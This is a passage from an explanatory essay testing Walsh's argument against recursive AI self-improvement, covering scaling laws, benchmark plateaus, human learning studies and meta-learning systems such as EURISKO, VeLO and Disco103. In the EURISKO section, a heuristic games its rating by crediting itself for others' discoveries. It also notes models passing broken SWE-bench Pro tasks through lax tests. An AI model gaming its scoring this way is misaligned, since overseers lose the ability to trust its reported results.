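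L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with a standard error of 0.03 on the floor. In the table, each row has ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens as the row above, so it takes about a hundred times as much computing.

| Weights | Training tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
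| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.88 |

The gain from each hundredfold increase shrinks from 0.40 to 0.18 to 0.08, although nothing has gone wrong with the method. Each increase removes a little over half of the loss above the floor, and less and less of that remains. (The largest models behind the formula had about 16 billion weights, so the last two rows are extrapolations.)

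If developers add weights without adding text, progress ends sooner. Most large models of the time trained on about 300 billion tokens, for which the data term is 0.13, so their loss would stay above 1.95 even with infinitely many weights. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, but gave it 70 billion weights and about four times as much text. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Enlarging Gopher without adding text would have brought it closer to a plateau caused by a shortage of text.

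E is easy to overinterpret. It is the floor on loss for predicting one collection of text, split into tokens in one way. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 16 percent, but we can't infer from this how good a model at the floor would be at mathematics or AI research. The fit also can't separate true unpredictability from error that this family of models would keep at any size. The estimate is uncertain too, since the correction raised E by 0.12, while the formula puts Chinchilla itself only 0.16 above the floor.

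Predicting a plateau from the early part of a curve is harder still. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for constants that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the computing of the largest run. The most and least optimistic fits gave estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the data set. Some practical advice holds despite this uncertainty. For instance, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the recommended balance between weights and tokens.

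The exponents a and b depend on the method as well as the text. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for models and training approaches with larger exponents, since the loss would then fall faster as weights or tokens are added. Larger exponents would increase the capacity to improve without changing the floor.

### Why tuning runs out

The simplest way to tune a method is to try settings at random and keep the best. Suppose the resulting accuracies follow a bell curve with a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 10 settings then scores about 91.5 percent, the best of 100 about 92.5 and the best of 1,000 about 93.2. The 90 runs after the first 10 add one point, and the next 900 add only 0.7. A setting that scores at least 95 percent, five standard deviations above the mean, would turn up about once in 3.5 million tries.

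Real accuracies only roughly follow a bell curve. They often cluster just below some best value, with a long tail of failures, and in that case returns diminish even faster. Better search programs find good settings in fewer runs, but they can't exceed the accuracy of the method's best setting.

Some of the gain is also luck. On a test with 10,000 items, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent has a standard error of 0.3 points. If 1,000 models all had this true accuracy and made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would score about a point above average, but that lead would vanish on a new test.

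Feature engineering eventually stops improving results because a hand-made feature is a summary, and the learning algorithm has no access to what the summary left out. A filter that receives the number of links in a message, but not the links themselves, can't learn which websites are fraudulent. Tuning won't recover that information, so somebody has to think of another feature or switch to a method that works from the raw message.

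Poor tuning can make an old method seem to have reached its limit when it hasn't. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, applied the same large-scale automatic tuning to several kinds of network, and the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, beat its more recent rivals. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared variants of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training two networks against each other. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original from 2014. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested methods for teaching a network which images are alike. Under equal conditions, the new methods were at best slightly better than ones more than a decade old, although researchers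 had claimed large advances.

These results fit Walsh's view that learning algorithms improve slowly, since some of the reported advances were only differences in tuning. They also weaken his evidence from plateaus, because researchers moved on from the older methods before finding that they could still be improved.

### New methods start new curves

The ImageNet contest shows how abruptly a plateau can end. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the program's five best guesses. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edges in patches of the picture, and got 28.2 and 25.8 percent of the photographs wrong. In 2012 the best program of this type got 26.2 percent wrong. AlexNet, which learned its own features from the pixels, got 15.3 percent wrong, as Krizhevsky,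 Sutskever and Hinton reported that year in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

Methods based on hand-made features had levelled off, but image recognition could still improve. Researchers had been building small networks of AlexNet's type since the 1980s, and large data sets and graphics processors had now made a big one practical. An engineer in 2011 could not have learned from the flattening scores of the leading entries that a better method already existed.

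The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by the researcher Keller Jordan, shows the same thing in much smaller steps. Contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, as fast as they can on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. They may change almost anything about the model and its training, but not the stream of text it learns from. The starting time was 45 minutes, on 28 May 2024, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Since the hardware and the target stay the same, a new record has to come from a better method or faster code. Larger models reach losses well below 3.28, so irreducible error isn't an obstacle either.

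The first new record, 31.4 minutes in June 2024, came largely from tuning the learning rate, along with a different way of encoding each token's position. In October a new optimiser called Muon cut the time to 24.9 minutes by changing the update rule itself. The ordinary rule moves each weight according to its own slope. Muon calculates the step for a whole table of weights at once and evens it out, so that a few dominant directions don't account for most of the movement. By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes.

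Later progress came from many small changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks down the progress over one stretch of 2025 into sixteen changes, with rough estimates of the time each saved. Ten changes to the model and its training together saved about 19 seconds, and six engineering changes saved about 9. No single change saved more than 4 seconds. In June 2026 the record fell from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a social media post relayed by Backlist's *@ypwang61*. The post credits AI-driven work by a group called Recursive.

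The record time has fallen by a factor of about 35 in two years, with most of the drop coming early. It halved about every two months up to January 2025, and only a little more than once in the 17 months that followed. New methods can themselves become harder to find. It is also unclear how many of these tricks would help a model a thousand times larger, because contestants select them for a very short run on a very small model.

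In 2026, after scores on SWE-bench Verified had flattened, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI later estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks, like some in SWE-bench Verified, were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable. Models can still pass some broken tasks, because the tests are lax enough to accept an incomplete fix. This helps explain how a model could score 80 percent despite the faults, and part of the rise may therefore not reflect real improvement.

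The other case is FrontierMath's Tier 4. When it opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, and the problems looked out of reach. Within a year, the top scores were several times as high. Faulty answers in the benchmark explain only part of the low initial scores, because 31 of the original 50 problems needed no correction, and the best model at launch also failed nearly all of those.

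### From a plateau to a conclusion about self-improvement

A plateau shows that one method has stopped improving on one measure under one kind of effort. To draw a conclusion about the system's capacity to improve, researchers would first have to rule out a faulty test, a shortage of data and a task that is partly unpredictable. They would then have to show that no better method was within reach. Tuning can't show this, because it only adjusts the method that has levelled off.

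Walsh infers from engineers getting stuck that a machine would get stuck too, which is reasonable when the obstacle is a lack of ingenuity. When the obstacle is irreducible error, even a superhuman engineer would be stuck, so the failure isn't evidence about anyone's ability. In other cases, the engineers were stuck only until they changed methods. A system that could only adjust its own settings would be stuck in the same way, but one that could write and test new training programs could change methods too.

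The evidence on the historical question favours Walsh. People chose Chinchilla's balance of weights and data, designed AlexNet, and invented Muon. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, later set coding agents to work on the speedrun, it found them very good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods. But they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records from people to keep improving. One agent could spend hours on the same group of settings.

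That is close to the plateau Walsh described, except that a machine is doing the tuning. But the finding is about particular agents, and it came from watching them look for better methods. A flat benchmark curve could not have revealed this weakness, and it can't show whether later agents will share it.

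## What does human learning show?

Walsh's other evidence was an analogy with people, who in his view learn tasks more easily than they learn to learn, and whose IQ scores have risen only slowly. He had also claimed that people use only a fraction of their brains, to support his guess that electronic brains might "never get beyond a fraction of their fundamental capabilities". By 2017 he had cut that claim but kept the guess. Psychologists have used several methods to compare learning tasks with learning to learn.

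### A century of rising test scores

Test makers periodically rescale IQ scores to keep the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Without this rescaling, average scores would have climbed for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Overall scores rose by 2.8 points per decade. Scores for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose by 4.1 points per decade, and scores for crystallized intelligence, the ability to use learned knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 2.1.

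Walsh's word "slowly" is fair for any one decade, but at 2.8 points per decade, the gain over the whole period is about 29 points. Someone with an average score in 2013 would have beaten about 97 percent of the people who took the tests in 1909.

The rise has since weakened, and in some places scores have fallen. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites one review that found declines in seven European countries and a wider synthesis that found declines in 13 countries across four continents. According to *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, one possible reason is that the factors that raised scores, such as better nutrition and medical care around birth, have reached a ceiling or bring diminishing returns. Some declines may also come from the tests. In Norway, arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply in the mid-1990s, and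 *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that researchers have blamed digital calculating tools and outdated vocabulary questions.

Neither the rise nor the fall in IQ scores is much evidence about learning to learn. An IQ test measures task performance (how many problems someone can solve in one sitting), not how fast they would improve with practice. The gains may also be in particular skills rather than general ability. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different kinds of test weakened. Better nutrition is not an attempt by learners to improve their own learning, so its slow effects can't show how hard such an attempt would be.

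### Memory training and schooling

Working-memory training is a better test of Walsh's claim, because people often do it hoping to become better thinkers in general. Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it. In a common exercise, n-back, people watch a sequence of letters and press a key whenever a letter matches the one n places earlier. Psychologists call the resulting improvement on other, similar memory tasks near transfer, and improvement on dissimilar tasks, such as reasoning or arithmetic, far transfer.

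In 2016 Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises their findings in standard deviations. Trained people beat the control groups by about 0.8 on the tasks they had practised or very similar ones, by about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and by less than 0.1 on average on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic. On an IQ scale, these gains would be about 12 points, about 4.5 points and less than 1.5 points.

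Even the small effect on reasoning may be an overestimate. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* notes that the five largest effects on nonverbal ability came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose, which is hard to explain as a benefit of training. More recently, *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* combined six meta-analyses and found only a small gain in working memory itself, and *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* found no evidence that general cognitive training makes people better at sport.

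*What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* suggests a possible explanation, that people learn strategies that work only on certain tasks. For example, someone might learn to group letters into memorable chunks, which wouldn't help with a geometry problem.

These results support Walsh, but such training programmes may last only 10 or 12 hours. School lasts years, and it does raise scores on tests of general ability. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) analysed 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They found that each additional year of education added roughly 1 to 5 IQ points, and that the gains lasted across life and extended to every broad category of ability they studied.

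The estimates depend on how researchers separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of abler students to stay in school longer. Studies that compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school give 5.23 points for starting a year earlier. Studies of laws that lengthened compulsory schooling give 2.06 points a year. The smallest estimate, 1.20 points for a year of higher education, comes from studies that adjust for an earlier test score. It is also the least secure, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues. An earlier test measures ability imperfectly, so some of the ability it missed can look like an effect of university.

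One of the best natural experiments comes from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Different areas made the change at different times, more or less at random. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how researchers used the military entrance tests of more than 100,000 young men to estimate a gain of 3.7 IQ points per year of school. At that rate, two extra years would add 7.4 points, about as much as the Flynn effect adds in 26 years.

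So people can raise general ability on purpose, though a year of full-time schooling brings only a few points. Schoolchildren also rely on teachers, textbooks and a curriculum that other people spent centuries developing, rather than working out for themselves how to raise their ability.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made this dependence on other people the centre of his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, he wrote, and children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not speed up the factory.

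Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world or solve most of its great problems. No individual has designed an intelligence greater than their own. If superhuman AI is ever created, he wrote, civilisation as a whole will create it, and the AI will be no more able than any one of us to design something greater by itself.

Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He said he was judging only Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

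Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, as proof that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds without any patterns, and ours has many. He illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads at

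(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at one half before any flips, and at about 0.67 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A program that always predicts heads with probability 0.73 is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn that another coin comes up heads only 7 percent of the time. But if the sequence runs heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, the rule learns only that a third of the flips are heads, whereas a person soon predicts every flip. Some learners are therefore more general than others, even though none is best in every conceivable world. This answers the theorem, but it doesn't settle how much a learner depends on its surroundings.

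Yudkowsky accepted that any learner needs some experience but denied that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself for three days and far surpassed the best human players. But *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay, points out that self-play supplies virtually unlimited data for Go, but not for the world in general. For example, an AI can't use self-play to find out whether a new drug works.

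Yudkowsky gives a better answer about geniuses. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but this doesn't show that people can't reach the moon. Human brains are all very similar, and even Einstein's was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average. Einstein also couldn't have had much complex mental machinery that other people lack. If an ability needed ten genetic components, each present in half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten (½¹⁰), so natural selection would have little chance to build up the ability. The limits of exceptional people are therefore poor evidence about a machine with a very different design.

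As for civilisation, he pointed to a chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online. People pool their thinking badly, partly because speech is slow, so a single system might outperform a large group. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players and their recorded games. His win shows that one mind can beat a crowd after learning from civilisation, which is compatible with much of what Chollet said.

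### Chiang's challenge to clever people

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang sharpened the argument from IQ in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. He argued that many people have IQs of 130 and a few have IQs of 160, but none of them can raise someone else's from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than creating a mind greater than one's own. Like Chollet, Chiang thought that recursive self-improvement happens to civilisations rather than individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang's essay, mostly accepts this but argues that there is "more than one way to Rome".

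Chiang's examples show that a very intelligent person need not understand how intelligence works, which supports the logical half of Walsh's argument. They are weaker evidence about machines. A teacher, however clever, can't rewire a pupil's brain and has to work through what the pupil sees and hears. Programmers can change a program's code directly, which is how they have turned weak chess programs into ones that beat every human player, including the programmers.

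### How groups got better at improving

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, divided an organisation's work into three levels. Level A is doing the job, level B is improving how people do it, and level C is improving how they improve it. In a hospital, treating pneumonia is level A and finding a better drug for it is level B. Developing the randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which drug, was level C, because it gave doctors a more reliable way to tell which drugs are better.

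IQ tests measure something like current mental ability, and memory training is an attempt to improve it. Raising the capacity to improve takes better ways of learning, and the best human evidence for this comes from history. Writing let people build on discoveries without having to remember them all or meet the discoverers. Experiments let them find out which of their ideas were wrong.

Numerals are an especially clear case. Multiplying XXVII by XIV is awkward, but 27 × 14 splits into 27 × 10 and 27 × 4, which makes 270 + 108, or 378. Anyone who knows the multiplication table up to nine can multiply numbers of any length this way. *Limits to Learning*, drawing on Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution, says that Roman numerals probably held back Western mathematics because they are cumbersome and have no zero. Better numerals made it easier both to do sums and to discover more mathematics.

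The essay argues that human brains 10,000 years ago were already capable of much more than people then did with them. People lacked the accumulated knowledge and the training. Most people, for example, turned out to be able to read once somebody taught them. This fits the sentence Walsh deleted, that people use only a fraction of their capabilities, but not his remark that we struggle to change it, because societies did change it without redesigning the brain.

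Groups were often very slow to improve. Roman numerals dominated the West for more than a thousand years, and their replacement came from outside, through scholars such as Fibonacci and Latin translations of Arabic texts. For most of that time, individual cleverness did not produce the improvement. Chollet and Chiang are therefore right that groups have done most of the improving. But this doesn't rule out machines, since a laboratory of people and AI agents is also a group, and so are many copies of one model working together.

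Chollet argued that civilisation has improved itself at a roughly linear rate, and that no complex real-world system keeps growing exponentially. Yudkowsky countered that world GDP has grown roughly exponentially. This refutes the general claim, but exponential growth can still be gradual. An economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies, though ideas becoming harder to find could have the same effect.

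### Where people and software differ

The difference that most weakens Walsh's analogy is that engineers can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, as easily as any other large file. If one copy acquires a better way of learning, the others can have it the same day. Every child, by contrast, starts from scratch, and schools spend more than a decade passing on what other people already know.

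Software is also easier to edit and test. Engineers can change any weight in a model or any line of its training program, then compare the new version with the old one on identical data. The Norwegian researchers had to rely on a school policy that happened to suit their study and on tests that men took years later. But engineers still have to work out what to edit, and they can't simply look through a large model's billions of weights to find the ones that make it learn slowly.

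Speed matters too, though probably less than it seems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) responds to Walsh by citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that an artificial general intelligence might think up to a million times faster than a human. But Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because their computers would not have sped up. By Amdahl's law, even that guess assumes that only about 2 percent of researchers' time now goes to work that can't be sped up. That share seems too low for anyone who trains large models, unless the faster researchers switched to much smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expected.

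Other parts of the analogy hold. Memory training gives people narrow gains, and Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in software agents, which became better at their own tasks but not at improving agents for a new task. The causes may differ, but in both cases a higher score on the practised task was a poor indicator of more general improvement.

People and machines also need good feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human expertise and reports that weather forecasters and chess masters become highly skilled because they find out quickly whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often never find out, and in fields like theirs, experienced practitioners may be little better than novices.

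Learning to learn is harder than learning a task, perhaps because feedback takes longer to arrive. A student of French can find out in seconds whether she got a verb right, but she needs months to find out whether a new way of studying is better than her old one. Software has the same problem, since testing a new training method takes a whole training run. Unlike students, computers can do thousands of small runs at once, but each run still takes far more computation than checking one answer.

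## Can a machine discover a better way of learning?

Engineers usually look for a better training method by trying one, waiting for the run to finish and deciding what to change. Meta-learning automates this search. An inner loop trains a model by some rule, and an outer loop changes the rule so that the inner loop learns faster. Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep-learning algorithms had improved only because people improved them, and meta-learning is the most direct attempt to change that.

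### A loop around the learning rule

Ordinary training subtracts the learning rate times the slope of the error from each weight. Meta-learning replaces that product with a more flexible rule, U, which has adjustable numbers of its own, written θ:

new weight = old weight − U(slope; θ)

The inner loop applies this rule for a set number of steps. The model's final error depends on θ, because θ shaped every step, so the outer loop can move θ downhill too:

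new θ = old θ − β × slope of the final error with respect to θ

In the simplest case, θ is the learning rate. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its error is w². Training starts at w = 10 and lasts two steps. The slope of w² is 2w, so each step multiplies w by (1 − 2θ), and the final error is 100(1 − 2θ)⁴. With θ = 0.1, the final error is about 41 and its slope with respect to θ is about −410, so with β = 0.0005 one outer step raises θ to about 0.30. Another two-step run from w = 10 then ends with an error of about 2.3.

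So far, this is automatic hyperparameter tuning. If U is a small neural network, θ is all of its weights, and the outer loop can find rules that no one would have written down. The outer loop usually averages the final error over many tasks, because a rule that works for one task may not work for any other. Chelsea Finn of Stanford, quoted in Stanford HAI's *How to Make Artificial Intelligence More Meta* (2021), describes the aim as finding the structure that diverse problems share.

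But somebody had to choose β. If it had been 0.005 in the example, the outer step would have overshot, and the next run would have ended with an error of nearly 12,000. A third loop could adjust β, but it would need its own step size. However many loops people add, the top one follows a rule they wrote. Each loop also multiplies the number of training runs needed. If one change to θ takes 100 training runs and one change to β takes 100 changes to θ, one change to β takes 10,000 runs.

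A fixed rule at the top level doesn't prevent the levels below it from improving. Natural selection is a fairly simple process, and it produced animals that learn in minutes. The regress matters more when describing an experiment, because a machine that "improved its own learning" did so only below the level that people fixed.

### EURISKO and the 1987 thesis

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to get around the regress decades before deep learning. His 1976 program AM started with elementary ideas about sets and explored mathematics using a couple of hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has very few examples, try a more general one". It reached numbers and primes, then largely stopped making discoveries. Lenat thought the program needed new heuristics because those suited to sets didn't help much in number theory.

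EURISKO, the successor he built around 1980, stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic for improving concepts could also improve heuristics, including itself. Lenat used it to design fleets for a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller, which won the American championship in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. He reviewed its results as it ran and threw out the bad ones, and he gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first win.

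One of the new heuristics got a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat had to add code that the heuristics could not alter, so the system's top level was again a fixed rule written by a human.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why the approach had stalled. AM's mathematical concepts were very short Lisp programs, so a small random change to one often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics required much longer programs, and small changes to those mostly produced nonsense. A richer language for heuristics helped, but people had to design it. Lenat concluded that a program needs a great deal of everyday knowledge before it can discover much, and he spent the following decades entering it by hand in a project called Cyc. Most of what is known about EURISKO comes from Lenat's own accounts,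 so it is hard to say how much of its success was due to him rather than the program.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student in Munich, worked on the same problem in his 1987 thesis. He used genetic programming, which makes random changes to a population of programs and keeps those that score best, and applied it to the methods that make the changes. His later Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

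### Optimisers that train optimisers

An optimiser is the part of a training program that turns slopes into changes to the weights. The usual choice is Adam, which people designed in 2014. It adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's recent slopes, but users still have to tune its learning rate. A learned optimiser is a neural network that computes the weight changes instead.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues at Google trained a learned optimiser on about 6,000 small tasks, including training image classifiers and language models. Without any tuning, it did slightly better on average than Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task. It did slightly worse on a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger task than those it was trained on.

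They then used the finished optimiser in place of Adam in the outer loop, to train new learned optimisers from random starting weights. For 10,000 outer steps the new ones improved about as fast as they did under Adam, but performance got worse with longer training. Metz and colleagues compared this to the first time a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, can translate its own code. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how limited the result was, since a compiler doesn't get better by translating itself, and the learned optimiser trained new optimisers no faster than Adam did.

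A follow-up, *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), came closer to recursion. It replaced Adam with ten optimisers that started out random and trained one another. About every three hours, a program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimiser that was training it. For days the optimisers diverged or learned slowly. Then some became competent, which made them better at training the others, and progress sped up. After ten days on half a million processor cores, the best ones outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned for each problem.

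In this experiment, improvement did make further improvement faster. But the population of optimisers started from random weights, when almost any change would help, and the final comparison used the same tasks they had trained on. They went from useless to slightly better than a good human design, which is little evidence of how far the acceleration would have continued. The program that chose the winners also stayed the same throughout.

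### What 4,000 TPU-months bought

The largest attempt was VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer" (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). The project used roughly 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips, about a hundred times as much as the team's earlier work. VeLO assigns a tiny network to each weight of the model it trains. A larger network sets up these tiny networks and tracks how much training remains.

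The outer loop nudged θ in random directions, trained models to completion with each version, and compared their final errors to estimate which way to move it. VeLO learned some of the tricks that engineers use. Without being programmed to, it starts with small steps, enlarges them, and shrinks them again towards the end.

VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, each small enough to finish on one chip within an hour. It was more than 4 times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent. But it fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs of more than about 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it lost to an untuned standard optimiser.

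Metz and colleagues also repeated the self-training test, this time on about 4,000 machines. They had VeLO train a fresh copy of its own design. The loss fell at first, but then training diverged. VeLO successfully trained an optimiser of the simpler 2020 design, but no better than tuned Adam did. The team concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach". VeLO was a much better optimiser than its predecessor, but it still couldn't reliably train other optimisers, even though its practice tasks had included training some simple ones. This is a clear case of the gap Walsh described, in a system built specifically to train other systems.

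Training VeLO makes sense only if it saves later users at least as much computing as the training took. If VeLO really made their training jobs 4 times as fast, it would save three quarters of the computing, so it would reach that point once people had used it on jobs that would otherwise take about 5,300 TPU-months in total. It would never get there if it were no faster on the jobs people actually have.

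Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) checked this independently in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, using four workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. They ran VeLO against five human-designed optimisers with default settings and measured how long each took to reach a target. A score of 1 means an optimiser was fastest on every workload.

| Optimiser | Speed score on training data | Speed score on held-out data |
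|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW (a variant of Adam) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam (another variant) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to expect a run 75 percent as long | 0.16 | 0.74 |

VeLO was far behind Adam on training data, which its outer loop had optimised for. It also needed tuning after all, because the user has to tell it how many steps to expect. When given the full number, it missed the training target on one workload and reached it on another. When given 75 percent of that number, the results were reversed.

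VeLO had the best scores on held-out data, though, and those usually matter more to the model's users. Rezk and colleagues suspected that this was partly an accident. Some of the models were beginning to memorise their training data, so an optimiser that made slower progress on that data could do better on new examples. Four workloads are too few to settle whether VeLO's large speedups carry over to bigger jobs, but they do give reason to doubt it.

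### A machine-made rule for reinforcement learning

The agents in reinforcement learning are often game-playing programs, and the learning rule must use their rewards to determine which actions to make more likely. This is harder than learning from labelled data, and the rules people have devised for it leave more room for improvement. Under most of these rules, the agent predicts something, usually its future reward, and learns from its errors. For example, DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, predicts how much reward will follow each possible action.

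*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, from 2020, proposed using an outer loop to find both what an agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. In *disco rl*, the project page for their paper in Nature, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version at Google DeepMind. Their learning rule is a neural network that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for the agent to move towards. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the outer loop can find a use for them.

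At first the rule's weights are random, and agents that follow it learn nothing. Many agents, each in its own game, learn using the same rule. The outer loop calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts the rule to increase those rewards. Researchers can then freeze the rule and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The first finished rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it without further adjustment on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the practice games to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on three games outside both practice sets: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several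 benchmarks and worked well in unseen environments. The rule improved as the practice games increased in number and variety. Some of the unlabelled predictions had come to track upcoming large rewards.

Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, far less compute than VeLO required. Disco103 is the strongest evidence so far against Walsh's historical claim, because the outer loop found a competitive learning algorithm that no person designed.

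Two independent tests in 2026 had more mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared Disco103 with DQN on six games, using small agents and only 4 million steps each. DQN won four of the six. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, agents trained with Disco103 averaged 1.6 points, compared with 9.2 for DQN and 1.4 for agents trained with an untrained rule. Breakout was one of the games Oh and colleagues had used to discover the rule, but their agents were larger and took the screen as input, whereas Gaspard's used the console's memory. How well a rule works can evidently depend on the kind of agent used to discover it.

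Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested how well agents adapt when the controls of a simple catching game are reversed partway through. Disco103, a discovered learning rule, seemed to recover much better than DQN, with an advantage of 0.52 on a measure of performance after the switch. But both methods also learn from stored past experience, and when DQN was given a store of the same size as Disco103's, DQN led by 0.09. Its lead grew to 0.32 when its store was cleared at the moment of the switch. Disco103's apparent advantage came from how much outdated experience DQN was replaying.

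Luo also found that Disco103 uses a running memory of the agent's learning. Agents with this memory could learn when all rewards were multiplied by anything from a thousandth to a thousand, but they failed without it whenever the rewards were smaller than normal. The memory changes as an agent learns, but the rule's own weights do not, so an agent that masters Atari with Disco103 does not improve Disco103. People chose the methods used in the outer loop that produced the rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that comparisons between such methods are still scarce.

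### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches over programs instead of the weights of a rule. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user typically supplies. This is the evolutionary method of Schmidhuber's thesis with a much better source of changes, because a language model trained on code rarely proposes nonsense. Lenat and Brown had identified such nonsense as the difficulty with the longer Lisp programs.

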